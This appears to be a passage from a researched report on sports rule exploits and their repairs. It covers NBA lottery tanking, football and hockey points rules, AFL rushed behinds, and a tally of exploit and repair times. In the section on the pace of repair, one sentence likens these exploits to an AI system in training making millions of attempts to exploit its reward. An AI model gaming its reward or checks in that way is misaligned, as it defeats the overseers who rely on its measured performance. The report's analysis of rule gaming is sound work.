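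Houston won the coin flip for the first pick in 1983. The next season it lost 17 of its last 22 games. In one of those losses, which went to overtime, it played the 36-year-old Elvin Hayes for all 53 minutes, though he had averaged less than 13 minutes a game. Houston won the flip again and chose Hakeem Olajuwon. In June 1984 the league announced a lottery that would give all seven teams that missed the playoffs the same chance at the first pick.

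Equal odds removed the reward for finishing last, but they could hurt the weakest teams. Golden State had one of the two worst records in 1985 and received the seventh pick. From 1987 the NBA therefore limited the draw to the first three picks, so the worst team could fall no lower than fourth. From 1990 it also gave worse teams better odds, with 11 of the 66 lottery balls going to the worst team, ten to the next and so on down to one. In 1993 Orlando, which had won as many games as it lost, won the first pick for the second year in a row, this time with only one ball. Other teams were furious, and the league raised the worst team's chance of the first pick to 25%.

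The 1985 change was a repair against tanking. The changes of 1990 and 1994 were repairs against unfairness, and they restored some of the reward for losing. CBS Sports' *Complete history of the NBA Draft Lottery* gives the odds up to 2026, and WCCB Charlotte's *NBA’s board of governors passes anti-tanking changes to draft lottery* (2026) gives the new ones:

| Drafts | Chance of first pick: worst record | Fourth-worst | Tenth-worst | Best team in lottery | Lowest pick for worst team |
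|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–1986 | 14.3% | 14.3% | not in lottery | 14.3% | 7th |
| 1987–1989 | 14.3% (11.1% in 1989) | same | not in lottery | same | 4th |
| 1990–1993 | 16.7% | 12.1% | 3.0% | 1.5% | 4th |
| 1994–2018 | 25.0% | about 12% | about 1% | 0.5% | 4th |
| 2019–2026 | 14.0% | 12.5% | 3.0% | 0.5% | 5th |
| 2027–2029 | 5.4% | 8.1% | 8.1% | 2.7% | 12th |

### Did eliminated teams lose more when losing paid?

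Taylor and Trogdon (2002), in *Losing to Win*, compared three seasons, one under each of the first three systems. A team that can no longer reach the playoffs has nothing to gain from winning, so they asked whether such teams lost more often than playoff-bound teams, after allowing for the quality of both sides and for home advantage. Baylor University's *Are NBA Teams 'Losing to Win?'*, a press release about an earlier version of the study, gives the size of the effects:

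| Season | Games in season | Reward for a worse record | Eliminated teams compared with playoff-bound teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983–84 | 943 | Yes (coin flip and reverse order) | About 2.5 times as likely to lose |
| 1984–85 | 943 | None (equal odds) | No significant difference |
| 1989–90 | 1,107 | Yes (weighted odds) | More than twice as likely to lose |

These multiples presumably refer to odds, since a team that loses half its games cannot lose two and a half times as many. If so, an eliminated team with an otherwise even chance of winning a game would have lost it about 71% of the time in 1984 and at least 67% of the time in 1990.

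*Quantifying incentive (in)compatibility* (2021) points out that eliminated teams might lose simply because their players are disappointed. But disappointment should have been about as strong in 1985 as in the other two years, so it does not easily explain why the extra losing stopped when the reward for losing was removed and resumed when it was restored. Teams also cared about the 1985 draft, whose first pick was Patrick Ewing, one of the most coveted prospects of the era.

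The evidence is still limited. Seven teams missed the playoffs in each of the first two seasons and 11 in the third, and each counted as eliminated for only part of the season. With so few games, there could have been a modest amount of tanking in 1985 even though the difference was not significant.

*Tournament Incentives, League Policy, and NBA Team Performance Revisited* (Price, Soebbing and colleagues, 2010) extended the test to every game from 1977 to 2007. Its model controlled for lasting differences between teams and for differences between seasons, so a consistently bad team or an unusual year would not explain the result. Teams were more likely to lose late in the season in years when the reward for finishing last was greatest. Thirty years of data make it much less likely that Taylor and Trogdon happened to pick three unusual seasons.

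*Trust the Process*, a student thesis, repeated Taylor and Trogdon's test on the 2016–17 and 2017–18 seasons and got similar results for eliminated teams. It also used betting data, which suggested that the public overestimates the incentive to tank.

Win–loss records do not show how a team loses. *Quantifying incentive (in)compatibility* cites work by Fornwagner on the National Hockey League (NHL), which also has a draft. That work identified a concrete losing strategy, in which eliminated teams gave their better players less time on the ice. Low morale does not easily explain this, because coaches decide who plays.

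### The flattening of 2019

In 2013 the Philadelphia 76ers hired Sam Hinkie, who traded away the team's good veterans and planned to lose for several years while collecting high draft picks. Earlier teams had mostly tanked for part of one season. In October 2014 a proposal to flatten the draft lottery odds won 17 votes from the NBA's 30 teams, six short of the required three-quarters. Sam Presti, who ran the Oklahoma City team, had reportedly lobbied against it, arguing that small-market teams needed the draft to rebuild. A milder version passed in September 2017 and took effect with the 2019 draft.

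CBS Sports argues that this made tanking worse, because every place from fourth-worst to thirteenth-worst now had a better chance of the first pick. However, a team deciding whether to lose should care about how much its chance rises if it drops another place. The next table shows that change in percentage points:

| Move in lottery order, counting from the worst team | 2005–2018 | 2019–2026 | 2027–2029 |
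|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | +5.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4th to 3rd | +3.7 | +1.5 | −2.7 |
| 7th to 6th | +2.0 | +1.5 | 0 |
| 10th to 9th | +0.6 | +1.5 | 0 |
| 11th to 10th | +0.3 | +1.0 | +2.7 |

The 2019 rules reduced the gain from losing for most of the very bad teams and increased it for the better teams in the lottery. CBS Sports is right that the incentive moved up the table, but only from about ninth place upwards. It also notes that teams had a second incentive to lose. The league now drew four picks instead of three, so the third-worst team could fall to seventh, and a team could protect itself against such a fall by finishing even lower.

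The change may have worked at first. In 2017–18 the six worst teams used weaker combinations of players as the season went on, relative to the best they could have fielded in each game. In 2018–19 this pattern disappeared, even though the next draft included an exceptional prospect, Zion Williamson. But this compares only two seasons, and the worst teams' records were more spread out in the second, so an extra loss was less likely to change a team's place.

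By 2025–26 tanking was widespread. Five teams won fewer than 18% of their games after the mid-season All-Star break, which had never happened before. According to a count cited by CBS Sports, nine tanking teams won 12 games and lost 167 against the other 21 teams.

Other factors besides the 2019 odds contributed to this. The 2026 draft class was the strongest in several years. New contract rules had made it easier for stars to stay with their teams, so bad teams had fewer ways to acquire one outside the draft. Some teams had also traded their picks with protections, which let a team keep a pick only if it landed high enough. Utah would have lost its first-round pick to Oklahoma City if the pick had fallen outside the top eight.

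In September 2023 the NBA began restricting teams from resting healthy stars. *Tankers beware* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that Utah got around this in early 2026 by playing Lauri Markkanen and Jaren Jackson Jr. for three quarters of two close games and leaving them out of the fourth. The league fined Utah $500,000 under its rule against conduct detrimental to the league, which works as a spirit clause. It fined Indiana $100,000 for breaching the participation policy by holding three starters out of an entire game. Utah's owner pointed out that his team had won one of its two games.

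### The rules for 2027

On 28 May 2026 the NBA's owners approved a new lottery for the next three drafts, reportedly by 29 votes to one. The three worst teams get two balls each and the next seven get three each. Teams placed seventh to tenth in each conference enter the play-in, a short tournament for the last playoff places. The ninth and tenth seeds get two balls each, and the losers of the games between seventh and eighth get one each. There are 37 balls in total, so a team with three has a 3/37, or 8.1%, chance of the first pick.

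A team that finishes in the bottom three now loses a third of its chance of the first pick. But the three worst teams cannot fall below 12th, while other lottery teams can fall to 16th. No team can win the first pick two years in a row. The league can also reduce a tanking team's odds, move its pick or impose fines of up to $10 million, theScore reports.

theScore's *7 takeaways and questions about NBA lottery reform* expects the rules to stop the most shameless tanking but not all of it, since some reward for losing will remain as long as bad records bring better picks. Amico (2026), in *NBA’s new lottery gives teams reason to compete*, is more optimistic and thinks that teams have little to gain from scheming.

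The most obvious loophole is at the edge of the play-in, where a team that would finish tenth in its conference can raise its chance of the first pick from 5.4% to 8.1% by finishing eleventh instead. Ziller (2026), in *Watching for drop-outs*, expects teams to do this and calls it the main tanking risk under the new system. Bob Ferry, who ran the Washington team, warned in 1984 that a weak team might prefer to miss the playoffs. Dallas tanked its last two games in 2022–23 while it could still have reached the postseason, mainly to keep a protected pick.

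A tenth seed that drops out, however, gives up the chance to win two games and reach the playoffs, which bring in money and please supporters. The extra 2.7 points will therefore tempt mainly teams that expect to lose in the play-in. These are also the teams whose deliberate losing is hardest to tell from ordinary resting of players.

*From Metrics to Decisions in NBA Analytics* (Zhou and Guan, 2026) describes what a convincing test of the new lottery rules would need. Researchers would calculate how much one more loss on a given date changes the expected value of a team's pick, allowing for trades and protections, rather than label teams as tanking or not. They would then check whether line-ups weaken as that value rises. As a control, they would look at places in the standings where the new rules make no difference. If behaviour changed there too, something other than the lottery was probably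 responsible. The paper also recommends that researchers choose their measures before seeing the results and consider that teams may have adjusted their trades as soon as the league announced the change.

No such test of the new NBA lottery rules exists yet, because the first season under them began only in October 2026. Bellus (2026) reported in *How will the new NBA lottery rules affect tanking and team totals?* that bookmakers' preseason forecasts of team wins pointed to a more even league. An eighth of the way through the season, Bennett (2026) wrote in *NBA's anti-tanking rules are showcasing a bigger problem in the league* that the rules might be working but that it was too early to tell. Teams mostly tank late in the season, so seeing little tanking in November is weak evidence that the rules work.

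The new odds reduce the reward for losing, but they do not ensure that the best young players go to weak teams. Amico (2026) reports in *Rockets, tied for NBA's best record, have highest odds for No. 1* that in early December, Houston was tied for the best record in the league and also had the best odds of the first pick. A team with that record would not be in the lottery with its own pick, so the odds must come from picks it acquired from other teams.

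### Three points for a win

Football leagues traditionally gave two points for a win and one for a draw. England raised a win to three points in 1981, and most other leagues followed in the mid-1990s, hoping for more attacking play and fewer draws.

The change has opposite effects on level and leading teams. Under the old rule, a level team that attacked risked one point to gain one. Under the new rule, it risks one to gain two, so attacking is worthwhile even if the team is somewhat more likely to concede than to score. But a team that is a goal ahead now loses two points instead of one by conceding an equaliser, so it has more reason to defend, waste time and foul.

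Luis Garicano and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta measured both effects in Spain in *Sabotage in Tournaments* (2005). They compared league matches before and after the change, and used the same clubs' matches in the Spanish Cup as a comparison group because the Cup is a knockout competition and the points rule did not apply to it. The Bosman ruling of December 1995 was a serious confounder because it let players move more freely between European clubs and changed squads across the continent. It affected a club's league and cup teams alike, so the comparison removes much of its influence.

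Teams attacked more, but they also committed more fouls and other destructive play, and the overall number of goals did not change. Teams that were ahead used more defenders and allowed their opponents fewer attempts to score. Attendance also fell. The league had raised the reward for winning without specifying how teams should win, and stopping opponents helped them win as much as scoring did.

### The NHL's point for an overtime loss

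Until 1999, an NHL team that lost in overtime got no points, while a tie gave each team one, so many teams spent overtime protecting the tie. From the 1999–2000 season, the loser kept one point and the winner got two, so neither team could lose its point by attacking in overtime.

| | 1998–99 | 1999–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Games played | 1,107 | 1,148 |
| Games that reached overtime | 222 (20.1%) | 260 (22.6%) |
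| Overtime games decided by a goal | 60 (27%) | 114 (44%) |
| Games tied | 162 (14.6%) | 146 (12.7%) |

Far more overtimes produced a winner, as the league wanted. But the NHL also cut each side from five skaters to four in overtime that season, which left more open ice and would have helped teams score anyway. A simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

The side effect came before overtime, because the change gave evenly matched teams a shared interest in staying level late in the third period. A game that ended in normal time was worth two points in total, while one won in overtime was now worth three. If 44% of overtimes produced a goal, two evenly matched teams could expect 1.22 points each from reaching overtime, against one each from settling the game earlier. The rise from 20.1% to 22.6% fits this explanation, though a difference that size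 between two seasons could be chance. Banerjee, Swinnen and Weersink (2007), in *Skating on Thin Ice*, built a model that predicts bolder play in overtime and more cautious play before it, and reported data that agree with both predictions.

### Football's golden goal

In the 1990s FIFA tried ending extra time at the first goal, hoping this would encourage attacking and reduce penalty shoot-outs. The doubled goal that confused Barbados and Grenada was a variation on this rule.

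The share of World Cup extra-time matches that went to penalties changed little under the golden goal rule. It was 59% (ten of 17) at the three tournaments before the rule, from 1986 to 1994, and 56% (five of nine) at the two tournaments with it, in 1998 and 2002. A single different result among those nine matches would have moved the share by 11 points, so the sample is too small to rule out a substantial effect in either direction.

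Critics said that the golden goal rule made teams more cautious, because a mistake could not be corrected. But the rule also made scoring more valuable, so it is not obvious that evenly matched teams should have defended more. The clearer drawback was that it removed the play that would have followed a goal. In ordinary extra time, a team that falls behind has to attack, and those minutes are often the most open of the match. Football's rule-makers abandoned the golden goal in 2004, after a brief experiment with a "silver goal" that let play continue to the end of the half.

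### Baseball's designated hitter

Pitchers are usually poor batters. In 1973, baseball's American League began letting a specialist, the designated hitter, bat in the pitcher's place, in the hope that more scoring would bring back spectators. The National League kept its pitchers batting until 2022, apart from the shortened 2020 season. For nearly half a century, the two leagues played almost the same game at the same level under different rules, which allows a better comparison than is usually possible in sport.

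| Runs per team per game | 1971 | 1972 | 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American League | 3.87 | 3.47 | 4.28 |
| National League | 3.91 | 3.91 | 4.15 |

Scoring in the American League rose by 0.81 runs per team per game in 1973, the first year of its designated hitter rule. The National League, which did not change its rule, gained 0.24, a difference of 0.57. But 1972 had been an exceptionally poor year for American League hitters, so some recovery was likely. With 1971 as the baseline, the American League's gain falls to 0.41 and the difference to 0.17. Comparing the two leagues does not correct for regression to the mean when only one of them had a bad year.

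Goff, Shughart and Tollison (1997) examined a side effect of the designated hitter rule in *Batter Up!* and found that American League pitchers hit batters 10% to 15% more often than National League pitchers. They attributed this to moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when others bear the consequences. A pitcher who never bats does not have to fear being hit in return.

Batters may also have been hit more often under the designated hitter rule because the rule changed who was batting. Pitchers are usually weak batters, so opposing pitchers have little reason to throw close to them and rarely hit them. If pitchers were never hit while batting, replacing them, one batter in nine, with regular hitters would raise the rate by an eighth, or 12.5%, even if no one threw more recklessly. Steven Levitt made a related objection in 1998, arguing that pitchers were hit too seldom for the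 threat of retaliation to matter much. Comparing the leagues shows that batters were hit more often under the rule, but researchers need data on who was hit, and when, to find out why.

### The evidence from football codes

In *The effects of rule changes in football-code team sports*, Rennie, Chesson and colleagues (2024) found 46 studies that measured the effect of a rule change in matches. Twenty were about soccer, 16 rugby union, six rugby league and four Australian rules football. Almost half dealt with physical performance and tactics, a third with injuries, and most of the rest with scoring or competition points. The studies' designs varied too much for Rennie and colleagues to combine the results into an average effect.

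They checked each study against a 27-item methodological checklist and judged the evidence to be at high risk of bias. Some of that risk is unavoidable because governing bodies do not assign rules to leagues at random. But most of the studies also failed to account for other things that might have changed at the same time, and better design or analysis could often have accounted for them.

Results with a high risk of bias can still be correct, and some of these findings are useful. For example, changes to rugby's tackle rules led tacklers to aim lower, but the rate of concussion did not fall, so measuring only tackle height would have made the changes look successful.

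## How long exploits and repairs took, and how often a repair was exploited

The dates of individual cases give a rough idea of how long competitors take to find a weakness in a rule and how long officials take to close it. The tally in this section is original to this report and covers cases from the earlier sections and four new ones. Someone else coding the same history would make some different choices.

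### Coding rules

- A case counts if officials changed a rule to stop a tactic, advantage or piece of equipment that the old rule allowed. This excludes breaches, such as the Norwegian ski suits, and changes meant to make play livelier in general, such as three points for a win.
- Time to exploit ends at the first exploit with a known date. It stays blank if the old rule has no clear starting date.
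- Time to repair starts at the first exploit to attract wide attention and ends when the repair took effect, which may be months after officials announced it.
- Where only a year or season is known, the interval is in whole years.
- A repair *held* if no later exploit of it is known. Other repairs were *exploited*, or caused a *different harm*. The rest are *unclear*, because the evidence is disputed or too recent.

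### A worked example: rushed behinds in Australian football

In Australian rules football, a goal is worth six points and a near miss, called a behind, is worth one. If a defender forces the ball over his own line, the other team also gets one point, for a "rushed behind". The defending side then restarts play with a kick-in, so a defender in trouble can concede a point to get possession.

From 1940, the kicker restarting play had to wait until the goal umpire finished waving a flag, according to the Australian Football League's list of *Rule changes*. The AFL removed the wait for the 2006 season, so the rule in force dates from March 2006. World Footy News' *Rule Changes Galore for 2006!* (2005) attributed the season's set of changes to a wish to speed up the game. The kicker could then restart before opponents had organised themselves, which made possession more valuable.

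The first exploit is harder to date. AFL's *Rushed points under scrutiny* (2008) reports that deliberate rushed behinds rose from 2.0 per side per game in 2007 to 2.4 in 2008, but these averages don't show when the exploit began. In July 2008, with Richmond leading Essendon by six points near the end, Richmond's Joel Bowden put the ball through his own posts twice, and his team won by four. AFL's *Hold fire on rushed behinds Roos* (2008) describes this as the most scrutinised situation of the season, so this report treats it as both the first dated exploit and the first prominent one. The time to exploit is therefore two years and four months. That September, Hawthorn conceded 11 rushed behinds in the Grand Final and still beat Geelong.

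Kendall and Lenten believe that the 2006 change caused the increase, and Paul Roos, then the Sydney coach, also blamed quicker kick-ins. Neither they nor Roos compared the figures with those from before 2006, so the link is plausible but unproven.

The AFL's Laws Committee put forward seven possible repairs, including bringing back the wait for the flags. When the league asked the clubs what they would do if nothing changed, 13 of the 16 admitted that they would keep exploiting the rule (AFL's *New rushed behind rule for NAB Cup*). In the pre-season cup, the league tried out a free kick against defenders who rushed a behind under no pressure. The AFL Commission then made the rule permanent from 26 March 2009 (AFL's *Commission approves new rushed behind rule*), which puts the time to repair at eight months.

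Rushed behinds fell from 6.0 a game in 2008 to 3.8 in 2009, then rose to 5.0 by 2014. Their share of all scores fell from 3.1% to 2.1%, then rose to 2.9% by early 2015. These figures come from AFL's *Defenders on alert over rushed behinds says league* (2015), in which Mark Evans, the league's football operations manager, said players had become "a little bit more clever at disguising it". He counted only two free kicks for deliberately rushing a behind in 2014.

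The totals include behinds that defenders rushed under pressure, so they do not show exactly how much of the tactic returned. The league's figures for 2008 are also inconsistent. One article gives 2.4 deliberate rushed behinds per side, while another AFL report gives 2.4 per game. If the per-game figure is right, the fall of 2.2 in 2009 could mean that almost all deliberate rushed behinds disappeared.

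Evans's remark is enough to code the 2009 repair as exploited. For 2017, the league told umpires to penalise any defender who rushed a behind from beyond the goal square, or who had time and space to dispose of the ball. According to Essendon FC's *Rushed rule trial*, the league also tried a milder penalty in pre-season matches, replacing the free kick directly in front with a throw-up near goal. Umpires might have been more willing to award a milder penalty.

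In November 2026 the league announced another change to the kick-in, for 2027 (AFL's *Change to kick-in among five rule tweaks ahead of 2027 season*). It seems to let the player restart with a handball, a pass struck with the fist. The commentator Paul Hasleby objected that a player can already run out of the square and then handball (6PR's *‘Not crying out for it’* (2026)). No known exploit prompted this change, so it does not count as a repair.

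### Sprinters, goalkeepers and curlers

Athletics used to disqualify a sprinter only for a second false start, and some sprinters jumped early on purpose to unsettle the others. From 2003, the first false start in a race put the whole field on a warning, and anyone who false-started after that was disqualified. A slow starter could still jump deliberately to make faster starters more cautious, and he would receive only the same warning as everyone else. Critics accused sprinters of doing this, but a deliberate false start looks like a nervous one. Since January 2010, any false start has meant disqualification. Kendall and Lenten judge that the change worked as intended, but it also led to Usain Bolt's disqualification from the 2011 world championship 100 metres final.

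Football's back-pass law took effect in July 1992. Until then, a team protecting a lead could keep passing the ball back to its goalkeeper, who picked it up each time. The new law stopped goalkeepers from handling a ball that a teammate had deliberately kicked to them, but they could still handle a header. Players could therefore flick the ball up with a foot and head it back. Within weeks, FIFA told referees to caution anyone who used a deliberate trick to get round the law. This instruction was a small spirit clause, since it also covered tricks that nobody had thought of yet. It did not cover throw-ins, which goalkeepers could still handle until 1997.

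At the Winter Olympics in February 2026, Swedish players accused Marc Kennedy of Canada of touching a curling stone again after releasing it, and Kennedy denied cheating. By September, Curling Canada had adopted the World Curling rulebook for the new season, including an explicit rule on double-touching (TSN's *Curling Canada adopts World Curling rulebook, including new double-touch rule* (2026)). The case is hard to classify as either an exploit or a breach, but the table includes it because officials responded by clarifying the rule.

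### The tally

| Exploited rule | In force | First exploit | Repair in force | Time to exploit | Time to repair | Outcome of repair, with next exploit if any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caribbean Cup double goal | Jan 1994 | Jan 1994 | Dropped afterwards | 4 days | – | Held |
| Javelin balance | Apr 1986 | Jul 1990 | Nov 1991 | 4 yr 3 mo | 1 yr 4 mo | Held |
| Swimming's ban on devices | – | Feb 2008 | Mar 2009 | – | 1 yr 1 mo | Exploited, Jul 2009 |
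| Swimsuit thickness and buoyancy | Mar 2009 | Jul 2009 | Jan 2010 | 4 mo | 5 mo | Held |
| "Unfair" running shoes | – | Aug 2016 | Jan 2020 | – | 3 yr 5 mo | Held |
| Formula One compression ratio | 2026 season | Dec 2025 | Jun 2026 | 0 | 6 mo | Unclear |
| Skating's late-jump bonus | 2004 | 2017–18 | 2018–19 | 13 yr | 1 yr | Held |
| Boxing's scoring buttons | 1989 | Undated | 2013 | – | – | Different harm |
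| Taekwondo's sensors | 2009 | Undated | 2017 | – | – | Exploited, from 2017 |
| World Cup group schedule | – | Jun 1982 | Jun 1986 | – | 4 yr | Unclear |
| Olympic badminton draw | – | Jul 2012 | Aug 2016 | – | 4 yr | Held |
| Declarations in one-day cricket | – | May 1979 | Undated | – | – | Held |
| Cricket's run-rate rain rule | – | Jan 1989 | 1992 | – | 3 yr | Different harm |
| Duckworth–Lewis par score | 1997 | Jun 2009 | None | 12 yr | – | No repair |
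| FIFA ranking average | 2006 | 2017 | 2018 | 11 yr | 1 yr | Held |
| NBA coin flip | 1966 | 1983–84 | 1984–85 | 18 yr | 1 yr | Different harm |
| NBA weighted lottery | 1989–90 | 1989–90 (prominent from 2013–14) | 2018–19 | Under 1 yr | 5 yr | Exploited, 2025–26 |
| NBA flattened lottery | 2018–19 | 2025–26 | 2026–27 | 7 yr | 1 yr | Unclear |
| AFL quick kick-in | Mar 2006 | Jul 2008 | Mar 2009 | 2 yr 4 mo | 8 mo | Exploited, by 2015 |
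| AFL rushed-behind free kick | Mar 2009 | By 2015 | 2017 | 6 yr | 2 yr | Unclear |
| Two false starts per sprinter | – | Undated | 2003 | – | – | Unclear |
| One false start per race | 2003 | Undated | 2010 | – | – | Different harm |
| Passing back to the goalkeeper | – | Undated | Jul 1992 | – | – | Exploited, 1992 |
| Back-pass law | Jul 1992 | 1992 | 1992 | Weeks | Weeks | Held |
| Curling's double touch | – | Feb 2026 | Sep 2026 | – | 7 mo | Unclear |

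The time to exploit is known for 13 rules and ranges from zero to 18 years, with a median of four years and three months. The median is not typical, because five of the rules were exploited in less than a year and four after more than a decade. The quickest exploits needed only a particular set of standings or equipment that engineers were already developing. Exploiting skating's bonus took longer because it required a skater who could do seven jumping passes while tired.

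The long intervals probably overstate how long the exploits took to appear. The 18 years for the coin flip include any delay before evidence of the exploit appeared, and a basketball team could have lost on purpose in 1970 without anyone recording it.

The time to repair is known for 17 cases and ranges from weeks to five years, with a median of one year. Officials therefore usually acted faster than competitors had, once an exploit was prominent. But the median covers only exploits that officials eventually repaired. For example, a cricket captain can still exploit the Duckworth–Lewis par score by bringing on a fast bowler in bad light, and the median excludes this exploit however long it lasts.

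Of the 24 repairs, nine held, five were exploited, four caused a different harm and six are unclear. Half of the 18 with a clear outcome therefore held. Classifying a repair differently or including others would change that share slightly. The running-shoe limit counts as held because soles stopped getting thicker, though manufacturers make them as thick as the limit allows. Including three points for a win and the NHL's overtime point would add two repairs that caused a different harm.

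Most of the repairs that held either removed the reward for the exploit, as FIFA's new ranking formula did, or banned a whole class of equipment, as swimming did. The repairs that competitors exploited tended to leave the reward in place and make it harder to collect. For example, a defender in Australian rules football still gains from a rushed behind if he can appear to be under pressure.

Every repair that held has lasted more than six years, longer than the median time to exploit. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because many rules lasted over a decade before they were exploited. Some repairs have also had few tests, such as the badminton draw, which has been used at only three Olympics.

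### What sets the pace of repair

Sports usually change their rules between seasons, so repairs in skating, the NBA (twice) and the FIFA ranking each took about a year. Football's lawmaking body, the International Football Association Board (IFAB), votes on changes at an annual meeting, and they normally take effect on 1 July. If an exploit appears just after the meeting, its repair may have to wait for the next one.

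The repairs in badminton and World Cup football each took four years, but both were in place at the next tournament. Counted by opportunities to exploit the rules instead of by years, they were as quick as they could have been without a change mid-tournament. A badminton pair gets one chance at an Olympic exploit every four years, whereas an AI system in training may make millions of attempts before anyone changes its reward.

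Voting rules also affect how long a repair takes. Australian football's old governing council required a double majority for a change, and Kendall and Lenten count 17 rule changes from 1974 to 1993. There were 51 in the two decades after a Rules Committee took over in 1994. The NBA's requirement of a three-quarters vote delayed the flattening of its lottery by three years. A high threshold gives clubs that benefit from an exploit a chance to protect it, but it also prevents hasty repairs. In 2008, Roos complained that the AFL had changed one rule and might now have to change another because of it.

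Officials can act much faster if they want to. After a shot by Eddie Betts hit the goal umpire in a pre-season match and bounced back into play, the AFL changed the rule with immediate effect so that umpires could award the score the kick would have earned. Nobody had exploited the old rule, but the change shows that the annual cycle is only a habit. FIFA responded quickly to trick back-passes because it instructed referees on an existing law.

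Borrowing an existing rule also saves time. In February 1981, New Zealand needed six runs from the last ball to tie a one-day match, and Australia's captain, Greg Chappell, had his brother roll the ball along the ground so that the batsman could not hit it in the air. The rules for Test matches already prohibited underarm bowling, but the one-day competition had separate rules that allowed it, so the International Cricket Council only had to extend the ban. Curling Canada also adopted existing wording.

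Trials slow a repair down but can catch its faults. The AFL avoided this delay by running its 2009 trial in pre-season matches, and it rejected another rule it tried at the same time, a no-go zone behind umpires. However, players have less reason to look for tricks in a pre-season match than in a final, and the disguised rushed behinds became a problem only later.

English football is running a season-long goalkeeper-injury trial in 2026–27, which IFAB approved in July 2026, according to The FA's *IFAB to introduce a new goalkeeper injury trial for the 2026-27 season* (2026). A goalkeeper who receives treatment can normally stay on the pitch, and critics suspect some of going down so that teammates can get instructions from the coach. The trial takes longer than an emergency instruction, but competitions elsewhere that keep the old law can serve as a comparison group.

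Clubs also study new rules before playing under them. For 2026 the AFL introduced a free kick against the last side to dispose of the ball before it went out of bounds between the two 50-metre arcs. Collingwood FC's *AFL announce suite of rule changes* says the league had consulted all 18 clubs, as well as players and umpires. AFL's *How clubs plan to navigate rule changes in 2026* reports that clubs already expected players to find ways round the rule, such as touching a teammate's stray handball before it crossed the line. Players in the women's league had done this under a similar rule. Asking competitors how they would exploit a draft rule takes little effort, and their answers in 2008 and 2026 were frank.

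### When an exploit deserves its own rule

Officials do not have to repair every exploit. *Football and the Infield Fly Rule*, an essay in the UCLA Law Review, offers a test for which ones to repair, based on a baseball rule. A fielder could once let an easy catch drop on purpose. This trapped runners who had stayed near their bases, and the fielding team could get two of them out instead of just the batter. Baseball changed the rule for 1894 after a single play in 1893, and the batter is now out even if the fielder drops the ball.

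*Football and the Infield Fly Rule* argues that a special rule of this kind is justified only if a situation meets four conditions:

1. One side gains a lot at almost no cost, while the other loses a lot and gains almost nothing.
2. The side that gains controls the situation, and its opponents cannot counter it by ordinary play.
3. It gains by deliberately failing to do what the game expects of players.
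4. The gain is large enough that teams would do the same thing whenever the situation arose.

The 2012 Super Bowl came close to meeting all four. The New York Giants led by four points with 17 seconds left when they defended a play with twelve players, one more than allowed. The penalty moved New England forward five yards, but the play had used up eight seconds. The Giants probably did it by accident, although a former professional coach had designed a play that did it on purpose. From the 2012 season, officials stopped such a play before it began, so no time ran off. Having twelve players was already a breach, so this case is not in the table. The new rule also applies to innocent mistakes, but according to the essay this is harmless because a twelfth defender never improves the game.

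Bowden's rushed behinds pass the test because, with a six-point lead and little time left, conceding a point did his team almost no harm. Earlier in a match the first condition is doubtful, since conceding a point does real harm and Roos thought defenders under pressure needed the option. Under this test, the AFL could have limited its repair to the closing minutes. It instead chose a rule for the whole match with an exception for defenders under pressure, and players learned to fake being under pressure.

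A narrow rule can be exploited just outside the period it covers. The NFL ran ten seconds off the clock when a team fouled to stop the clock, but only in the last minute of a half. In November 2013 Atlanta committed a foul with about two minutes left, perhaps by accident. The clock stopped as though it had called a timeout, and Atlanta got the ball back with five seconds to play.

### Missing successes

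Kendall and Lenten looked for rules that misfired, and many of the cases in the table come from their review. A rule that worked without trouble for 30 years was unlikely to be included. The AFL's record gives some idea of how many such rules are missing. Kendall and Lenten identify one of its 51 changes as the probable cause of a later repair and suspect there were others, but most of the 51 evidently caused no trouble worth describing.

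People seldom write about successes such as the AFL's change to the centre bounce. The league shortened the run-up of the players who jump for the ball, because they were injuring a knee ligament when they collided. The rate of those injuries fell from 5.6 per 10,000 centre bounces in 1999–2004 to 0.9 in 2005–2008. The change was a safety measure and not the repair of an exploit, so it would not qualify for the table.

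A companion review partly corrects the bias by collecting rule changes that academics have proposed, some of which sports have adopted. Combining these with the failures still would not give a success rate, because the review is a collection of good ideas, not a random sample of rule changes. Calculating a success rate would require a complete list of one sport's repairs over several decades, including the unremarkable ones.

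Half of the repairs with a clear outcome held. The missing successes probably make that share too low, while undetected exploits make it too high. A repair counts as held when nobody has reported an exploit of it, and a team that finds a good exploit has good reason to keep quiet. Mercedes's rivals raised the alarm about its engine before the first race, but a defender who has learned to look hurried may never appear in the statistics.

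## What mathematical models say about rules that cannot be gamed

Mathematics can sometimes prove that a rule is safe from gaming, which a record of past cases cannot do. Given every possible outcome of a contest, a proof can show either that no competitor ever gains by doing worse or that some set of results would reward doing so. Other models describe a rule-maker who keeps adjusting a rule in response to competitors' latest behaviour, and give conditions under which the adjustments shrink towards zero.

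### When two routes to a prize reward losing

In a single league, under any sensible ranking, a team cannot gain by losing. It can gain by losing when the standings also affect something outside the league. *On the design of multi-stage tournaments when some results are carried over* (Csató, 2019) distinguishes three motives for playing badly: a benefit next season, as in the NBA draft; an easier opponent later on, as in Olympic badminton; and a certain gain under the tournament's own rules, as for Barbados.

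Pauly (2014), in *Can strategizing in round-robin subtournaments be avoided?*, modelled formats in which the top two teams in each group advance, and proved that, under several reasonable conditions, no such format can rule out cases where a team gains an easier opponent by losing. According to the University of Groningen's *Losing at the World Cup could be an advantage* (2014), this applies to every tournament organised like the World Cup.

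Vong (2017), in *Strategic manipulation in tournament games*, modeled players who compete in a series of group stages, want to get as far as possible and lose nothing by trying hard. The format is safe from manipulation if and only if just the winner of each group advances. When the runner-up advances too, second place may lead to an easier group than first.

Csató (2022) points out in *A paradox of tournament seeding* that the proof relies on players knowing which later group each finishing place leads to. A draw held after the group matches, like the one badminton adopted, takes away some of that knowledge. Admitting only group winners would guarantee that teams can't game the rule, but it would eliminate many more of them. At the 2026 World Cup, it would have left 12 of the 48 teams after the group stage instead of 32.

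A certain gain is possible when the same teams play in several tournaments and each team can use only one place in the next competition. Dagaev and Sonin (2018), in *Winning by Losing*, call such systems "generically incentive incompatible". The 2013 version of *Winning by Losing* contains an example with four teams and two leagues. The winner of each league advances, and if one team wins both, the spare place goes to the runner-up in League 1. Suppose that League 1 has ended with A first and B second, and that only B's match against A remains in League 2. The points in League 2 might be:

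| Team | Before the match | If B loses | If B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 |
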